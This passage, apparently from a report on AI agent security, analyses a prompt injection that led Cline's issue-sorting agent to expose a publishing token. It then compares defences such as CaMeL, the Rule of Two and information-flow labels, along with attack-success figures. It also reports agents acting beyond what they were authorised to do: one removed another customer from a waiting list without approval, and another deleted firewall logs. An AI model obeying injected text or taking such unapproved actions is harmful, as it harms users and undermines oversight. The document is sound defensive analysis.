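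Likhith argues that OpenClaw is a particularly dangerous payload because its background service keeps running after a restart, can run commands and has access to the user's passwords and keys. But this assumes the service was running, which Plate disputes. Plate's account fits the one-line script better. Likhith also mentions a serious flaw in older versions of OpenClaw, but the script installed the newest version.

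Snyk quotes another critic, security researcher Yuval Zacharia, who warns that if an attacker can send prompts to an agent remotely, "the agent is the implant". No one has shown that the attacker in this case could do that. Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline, also says that nobody turned OpenClaw into a weapon here. Snyk still advised affected users to replace any credentials on their machines, but Plate considered this unnecessary.

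Cline is therefore probably right that the package did little harm, although an unrequested agent with broad access to a machine is still a risk if someone later starts it. Bargury objects to the low rating because of the breach, not the package. A script that runs during installation can usually do anything the user can, so whoever had the token could have installed a program that steals passwords. Until 9 February, the thief may also have had the tokens for Cline's editor extensions, which many users update automatically. Cline audited the extension releases and found no unauthorised ones.

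*Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes a later, clearly malicious attack on a coding tool, in which an extension gathered information about the user's machine and tried to open a hidden connection for remote access.

### Which change would have broken the chain?

The table assumes that the attacker took the token through the sorting agent and the shared cache, as the evidence suggests.

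| Change | Effect on this attack | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't run commands or change files | Stops it | A misled agent sorts issues wrongly |
| The release jobs don't use the shared cache | Stops it | An attacker can still run commands in the sorting job |
| Nightly versions have their own publisher and package | Protects users of full releases | Users of nightly versions |
| npm accepts only short-lived credentials | Makes the stolen token useless by 17 February | An attacker publishes from inside the release job |
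| Cline tests that the exposed token no longer works | Stops it on 9 February | An attacker publishes before that date |
| A filter scans the titles of issues | Makes it less likely | Titles that pass the filter |
| The agent runs on a more resistant model | Makes it less likely | Repeated attempts |

Cline would have lost very little by removing the agent's access to commands, since sorting issues mainly requires reading them and adding labels or replies. Rizwan concedes that letting a model run commands while it reads untrusted text amounts to letting every GitHub user run them. Cline now says any future automation of this kind will be read-only. Keeping the release jobs away from the cache makes builds slower, but Snyk reasonably argues that integrity matters more than speed for a job that holds publishing tokens.

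Short-lived credentials and a proper test of the old token would have stopped the February release even if the attacker had got the token another way. Cline had already set up npm's equivalent of PyPI's Trusted Publishers, but Plate found that Cline hadn't disabled the older method, so npm still accepted the long-lived token. Cline also told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval, but anyone with the token could publish to npm without going through Cline's release process.

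If npm had accepted only short-lived credentials, this attack would have failed, because the attacker apparently waited almost three weeks to publish. But an attacker running code inside the release job could still have published immediately, before the credential expired. The package might even have carried a valid record of its origin, since it would have come from Cline's real release job.

Testing the old token would also have worked only because of that delay. Cline now tests credentials after revoking them, instead of relying on a management page. Replying to Khan earlier would have helped more. If Cline had removed the agent at any time before 28 January, the attacker couldn't have used this route.

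Filtering would have been difficult because genuine bug reports often mention errors, commands and packages, as an attack might. Snyk recommends never inserting user text directly into a prompt. Keeping that text separate might help somewhat, but the agent still has to read an issue to sort it.

Cline's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest attack success rate (0.5%) in the public competition described earlier, so the choice of model wasn't obviously careless. But according to Snyk, Khan's injection worked in every test he ran on his copy of the repository. A low average across many scenarios is weak evidence that one particular job is safe, especially when its configuration is public and an attacker can practise on an exact copy.

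A newer model would probably resist prompt injection better, but anyone could file as many issues as they liked. If each issue had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 139 of them would give the attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once. The maintainers might notice so many strange issues, but only if someone was reading them, and Cline had introduced the agent to reduce the work of reading issues.

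Cline's users could also have protected themselves. StepSecurity, the company Likhith writes for, flagged the altered version 14 minutes after its release. If the 4,000 downloads came at a steady rate, only about 115 would have happened by then. The altered version came from an ordinary user account and lacked the signed record of origin that earlier releases carried. Users would have avoided it with a two-day cooldown on new releases or an installer that rejected releases without the signed record. Plate notes that developers can realistically check for such records by hand only in the packages they choose themselves. The installer would have to check the hundreds or thousands of other packages that those bring with them.

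## Designs that limit the damage, and what they cost

If Cline's sorting agent had been unable to run commands, the attack would have failed even if the agent had followed every instruction in the planted issue. Several designs apply this idea more widely. Their developers assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and they build the rest of the system so that a fooled model can do little harm. This usually makes the agent somewhat less useful.

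### Three simple rules

The best-known rule comes from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned users against any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. To steal data this way, an attacker needs untrusted content to carry the instructions, private data to take and a channel to send it out.

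The invoice assistant has the whole trifecta. It reads order records, opens email from strangers, and sends text out in payment reference lines and order lookups. The company could close the outward channel by having code write the reference lines and moving the lookup to its own server. That would protect the order records, but a forger could still obtain a payment because breaking the trifecta only prevents data theft.

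Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers unauthorised actions as well. It allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: The agent processes untrustworthy input.
- B: It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

A bank account is a sensitive system, so a forged payment requires all three. With A and B, the assistant could read the emails, find the orders and list the payments due, but a clerk would have to release the payments. With B and C, it could pay invoices on its own but couldn't open email, so someone would have to type the invoices in. With A and C, it could answer suppliers' routine questions but couldn't access the orders or the bank account.

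If a task needs all three, Meta requires a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". A person who has to approve 200 payments a week is likely to tire, so code that compares each account with the supplier table would be better. The rule also applies to each session separately, which leaves a gap if the assistant has stored memory. A session that never opens email still takes in untrustworthy input when it loads a note that an earlier session wrote from an email.

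The third rule, which the NCSC's David C cites, gives a model no more privileges than the person whose text it is reading. If *P* is the set of things a person may do, a strict reading for a context with several authors is

P(context) = P(author₁) ∩ P(author₂) ∩ … ∩ P(authorₙ).

A supplier is allowed to submit invoices and ask about its own orders. A model that reads emails from two suppliers together is allowed only to submit invoices, because neither supplier is allowed to see the other's orders. The company would therefore need to run the model separately on each email.

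| Rule | A version of the assistant that complies | What it can no longer do | Can a forger still get paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta | Code writes the payment references, and lookups stay inside the company | Explain a payment in its own words, or use the outside vendor's lookup | Yes |
| Rule of Two | The assistant prepares payments, and a clerk releases them | Pay anything on its own | Only if the clerk approves the payment |
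| The reader's privileges | One run per email extracts the invoice, and a separate program pays | Pay, or see other suppliers' records, in the run that reads the email | Only if the program accepts an account number from an email |

### CaMeL: planning before reading the email

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) gives an agent more freedom than these rules do while still limiting what an email can change. Google DeepMind introduced it in 2025, building on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL's parts work together.

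Suppose the user again types, "Pay this week's invoices that match an order." A *privileged* model receives this request but none of the emails, and it writes a plan in the form of a short program:

```
for email in read_inbox("this week"):
    invoice = extract(email, [order_number, amount])
    order = look_up_order(invoice.order_number)
    if invoice.amount == order.amount:
        account = look_up_account(order.supplier)
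        pay(account, order.amount)
```

An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. At the second line, it gives the email to a *quarantined* model that has no tools. That model can return only the requested fields, here an order number and an amount. The interpreter stores them in variables, and the privileged model doesn't read their contents.

The interpreter also attaches a *capability* to each value, which records where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, the arguments and their capabilities. For payments, the company's policy might accept an account number only from the supplier table.

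Suppose the forger's email fools the quarantined model. That model can return a false order number or amount, but it can't make a payment, and this program has no step that takes an account number from an email. If the privileged model had included such a step, the interpreter would have found the email among the account number's sources and denied the payment.

Untrusted text therefore can't trigger a tool call that isn't in the plan, or supply an argument that a policy reserves for trusted sources. Like a parameterised query, this protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it works however the attacker words the text.

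This guarantee holds only if the interpreter and the policies are correct and the user's request is trustworthy. If the user pastes a supplier's email into the request, the privileged model will read it. CaMeL also treats the output of some tools as trusted. If the order lookup is one of them, a dishonest vendor could return false orders and the interpreter would label them as trusted.

### What CaMeL costs

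The privileged model has to plan for emails it hasn't read. If a supplier leaves a digit out of an order number, the lookup in the program above finds nothing, and the assistant can't search for a similar number unless the plan already includes that step. The company wanted an agent largely to handle invoices with errors like this one.

Papers differ on how much usefulness CaMeL loses. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo tests with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

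Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result in *AutoDojo*, which tested ten defences on five small, cheap models. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks the most. The choice of models may explain much of the disagreement, since a weak model is more likely to write a faulty program. A company that picks a cheap model for routine invoices will probably get results closer to those in *AutoDojo*.

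According to *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only change the prompt or filter the input, because the programs it generates are usually longer than an ordinary tool call. A delay of a few minutes would hardly matter for a weekly payment run, but it would matter more to a customer waiting for a reply.

Another cost appears when a policy denies a call late in a job. By then, the agent may have spent an hour on earlier steps and already changed something. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the whole plan before any tool runs. Their software turns the program into a diagram of every path it could take and tests each path against rules in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. A rule for the invoice assistant could be

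AG(account_from_email ⇒ A[¬pay U confirm]).

Here AG means "at every point on every path", and A[¬pay U confirm] means that no payment happens until the clerk has confirmed the account. If a path breaks the rule, the software sends a description of that path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. This kind of rule can also require something to happen eventually, such as a reply to every disputed invoice. CaMeL's own policies can't easily express that requirement because they apply to one call at a time.

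The check has to allow for any number of passes through a loop, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. It also can't replace runtime policies, because some of the values they depend on don't exist until a tool returns them.

### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's capabilities are a form of *information-flow control*, an older security technique in which software labels data and keeps those labels attached as the data moves. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses integrity labels, which mark data as trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality labels, which list who may read it.

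When the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result gets the more restrictive labels. It is untrusted if either piece was, and its readers are

R(result) = R(first) ∩ R(second).

If the accounts department and the buyers may read an order, and the accounts department and the supplier may read an email, only the accounts department may read a note based on both. The assistant can't copy that note into a payment reference, because the supplier could read it there.

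The paper requires a trusted context for any action with serious consequences. A call that sends data out needs either a trusted context or a recipient who may read the data. A user could therefore tell the assistant to send confidential figures to a supplier, but instructions in an email couldn't make it do so.

A system can't track labels precisely through a language model. If the model reads 20 trusted records and one email from a stranger, nobody can tell which of them influenced a particular word of its answer. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced a system called FIDES, cautiously labels the whole response based on everything the model read, so one email in the context would block every later payment in the session.

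FIDES avoids much of this by keeping untrusted data in variables outside the planning model's context, as CaMeL does. It can also label each field of a tool result separately. For example, the company could mark the date and amount in a bank record as trusted, but not the reference line, which the sender wrote.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) collects six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text can't trigger a harmful action. Most are simpler than CaMeL, which is an example of the fifth.

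| Pattern | How it could work with invoices | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks one of a few fixed actions from the user's request and never receives the results | Nothing through email, because the model doesn't read it |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads any email | Change what goes into a call, such as the account number |
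| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and returns only "invoice" or "not an invoice" | Get a file counted as an invoice |
| Dual LLM | The planning model handles the email's contents only as named variables | Change the value in a variable |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program | Change a value, unless a policy blocks it |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's words before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

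The map-reduce pattern limits the damage a hostile file can do by giving each file to a separate model and restricting what that model can return. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that looks for this month's invoices among a user's files and emails them to an accounting department. If one model read all the files, instructions in a hostile file could make it send confidential documents to the attacker. If each model reads one file and can return only yes or no, a hostile file can at most be counted as an invoice, which the attacker could also achieve by supplying a real one.

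The six patterns fit some jobs much better than others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues matched only the dual LLM pattern to a software engineering agent, whose next step often depends on what it has just read. They think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and they advise developers to build agents for particular tasks.

### What still gets through

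A fixed plan can still produce a wrong result from false data. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email the day's schedule to his boss. An injection in the calendar can't change the recipient or add a second email, but it can change the contents of the email.

In the CaMeL program above, the decision to pay depends on the order number and amount in the email. A supplier that hasn't delivered the goods could send an invoice with both correct, and the program would pay the supplier's genuine account as planned. To prevent this, the company would have to add a check for a delivery record. A model that resisted every injection would make the same payment, because the email contains no injection.

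Attacks can also succeed when policies are too loose. Ma and colleagues point out that CaMeL and a similar defence called ROPE withstand reworded attacks only if their policies are correct. If the assistant may update the supplier table from emails, and the table doesn't store where each entry came from, the system labels the forger's account number as untrusted when writing it to the table but as trusted when reading it back.

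A message between agents can lose its label in the same way. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* studies injections that pass from one agent to another, for example after the first reads a hostile database entry. If the second agent treats the first one's message as a trusted request, its privileged model will plan from text an attacker influenced.

The user's wording also affects how much protection is possible. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks into three groups by how much the request left open. Some requests named the action and every detail. Others named the action but left details to a file, as in "Pay the bill". The most open ones told the agent to do whatever a list said. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, a fixed attack succeeded on 87.5% of the most open tasks, and on 63.9% and 43.3% of tasks in the other two groups.

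ROPE, Progent and another defence that restricts actions, DRIFT, kept the rate at or below 11% for every group. On many of the most open tasks, Progent and DRIFT did this by allowing only tools that read data. An agent limited to those tools couldn't carry out harmful items on the list, or legitimate ones that changed anything. The company can write a useful policy for "Pay this week's invoices that match an order" because it belongs to the middle group, but "Deal with today's email" would be much harder to protect.

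### The Five Eyes guidance

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US have issued joint advice on agents. The NSA (2026), one of the six, announced it on 30 April. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests they consider whether a simpler tool would do the job, or whether the process is needed at all.

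One of its scenarios closely resembles the invoice assistant. An organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

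Under a strict reading of this advice, the invoice assistant could sort and match invoices but shouldn't pay them. The guidance doesn't entirely rule out payments, because it also recommends giving an agent more autonomy in stages and requiring approval for high-impact actions. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary. The summary from CISA (2026), the other US agency, also puts limits on autonomy ahead of layered defences and monitoring.

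The guidance is a long checklist based on invented scenarios. It includes no measurements and gives little indication of which items matter most. It recommends some measures that have done poorly in tests, such as having agents check one another's output. But its general advice to expect unexpected behaviour and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" is sound.

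### Containing and repairing the damage

Isolation limits what a hijacked agent can reach. The agencies recommend keeping high-risk agents in separate environments, so that an attacker who takes over one can't reach the others. Replit applied the same idea when it separated its development and production databases. Some developers also offer a "logged out" mode, in which a browsing agent works without the user's credentials. An injected instruction can then do much less, but the agent can't do tasks that need those credentials, such as checking the user's bank balance.

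Limits on outgoing traffic have the longest track record against data theft. Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had found flaws that allowed such theft, and noted that vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes a more selective limit that stops an agent from automatically opening any web address that isn't already publicly indexed. An address containing a stolen secret would be new, so the agent wouldn't open it automatically. This doesn't stop data from leaving in a payment reference, because the company has to keep that channel open.

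Short-lived credentials help only when a thief waits before using them, as the thief in the Cline case did. The agencies also want software to check authority at every call. In one of their scenarios, a support agent checks its permissions only at start-up and keeps relying on them, and an attacker uses them to reach customer accounts. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. The invoice assistant, for example, could pay a forger using a genuine, newly issued bank token.

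The evidence for undo comes mainly from incidents such as the PocketOS deletion. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported a case in which an agent completed a user's task partly by removing another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it. The guidance recommends rolling the agent back to a known good version, but that only corrects its future behaviour. The company could make payments reversible by holding each day's orders in a queue until the evening, when a clerk could still cancel them.

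Someone has to notice the problem before the queue empties, which requires useful logs. A line such as "paid €3,200 to a supplier" would look normal even after a forgery. If the log also recorded that the account number came from a stranger's email, an automatic alert could flag the payment. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it.

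Finally, operators need a way to stop the agent. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed live monitoring and a way to interrupt or halt an agent among the controls organisations may need. Summer Yue's experience with OpenClaw suggests that the stop control should be outside the conversation. Ending the agent's process may not be enough, because a payment that has already reached the bank can still go through. The company should also be able to cancel the agent's credentials and empty its payment queue.

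None of this evidence shows how much each measure lowers the overall risk. Incidents show which control was missing but give little evidence of how often the same control fails elsewhere.

### Hard limits or better models?

Few specialists would rely on a single kind of protection, but they disagree about how much an agent should be able to do when its only safeguards are its own training and a monitor.

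Willison wants firm limits and is deeply suspicious of guardrail products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". Results from Ma and colleagues support his view. Their automated attacker revised each text over six rounds, with success or failure as its only feedback. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but the revised attacks succeeded 28% of the time. Against another filter, DataFilter, revision raised the success rate from 12.6% to 33.4%.

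The same study also gives some support to relying on better models and monitoring. With no added defence, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time. Adding DRIFT cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 70.2% to 45.6%, a large loss when the fixed attack already failed almost every time. Filters built on capable models can also score very well. In *PromptArmor* (2025), a filter using GPT-4.1 lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 54.53% to 0.00%. However, that test used existing attacks, and PIGuard's perfect score on fixed attacks didn't last.

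Evidence from products is harder to interpret. Willison takes Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default as a sign of real confidence in it. The earlier results for auto mode and Anthropic's newest models support that confidence, but most of them come from Anthropic. Good average results also don't limit the damage one successful attack can do.

In its brief of 3 June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says that agent security shouldn't rely on detection alone and supports fixed limits that no text in the context can override. It also warns that these limits alone may not give the desired balance of security and usefulness, and recommends adding classifiers. The brief somewhat oversells CaMeL by claiming that it can always trace each piece of data to its exact origin. After a model has processed several sources, CaMeL can only list all of them.

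Whether a strict design is worthwhile depends on how much an attack could cost. Suppose DRIFT's loss of 24.6 percentage points applied to the company's 200 weekly invoices. The clerk would handle about 49 more invoices a week, which at five minutes each and €30 an hour would cost about €123. Suppose also that each attack on the unprotected assistant has a 1% chance of success and that DRIFT would stop every attack.

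- If a successful attack costs €3,200, each attempt carries an expected loss of €32, and DRIFT pays for itself at about four attempts a week.
- If a hijacked assistant could send 100 payments of €5,000, each attempt carries an expected loss of €5,000, and one attempt every 40 weeks is enough.

A weekly spending cap and a check against the supplier table would prevent most of the larger loss at very little cost. The company could then reasonably let a good model read and match invoices under a monitor. Hard limits are therefore easiest to justify for the few actions that the company can describe in advance, and better models for work where nobody can write the rule.

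People who assemble their own agents have fewer options. Someone who connects a mailbox, a browser and a payment service through MCP usually can't install an interpreter between them or write policies for their tools. Willison notes that designs like CaMeL are for developers and don't help these users, who can only avoid the dangerous combination. Meta suggests that tools could declare which of its three properties they add to an agent, so that the agent's software could warn the user or ask for approval when a new tool would give the agent all three.
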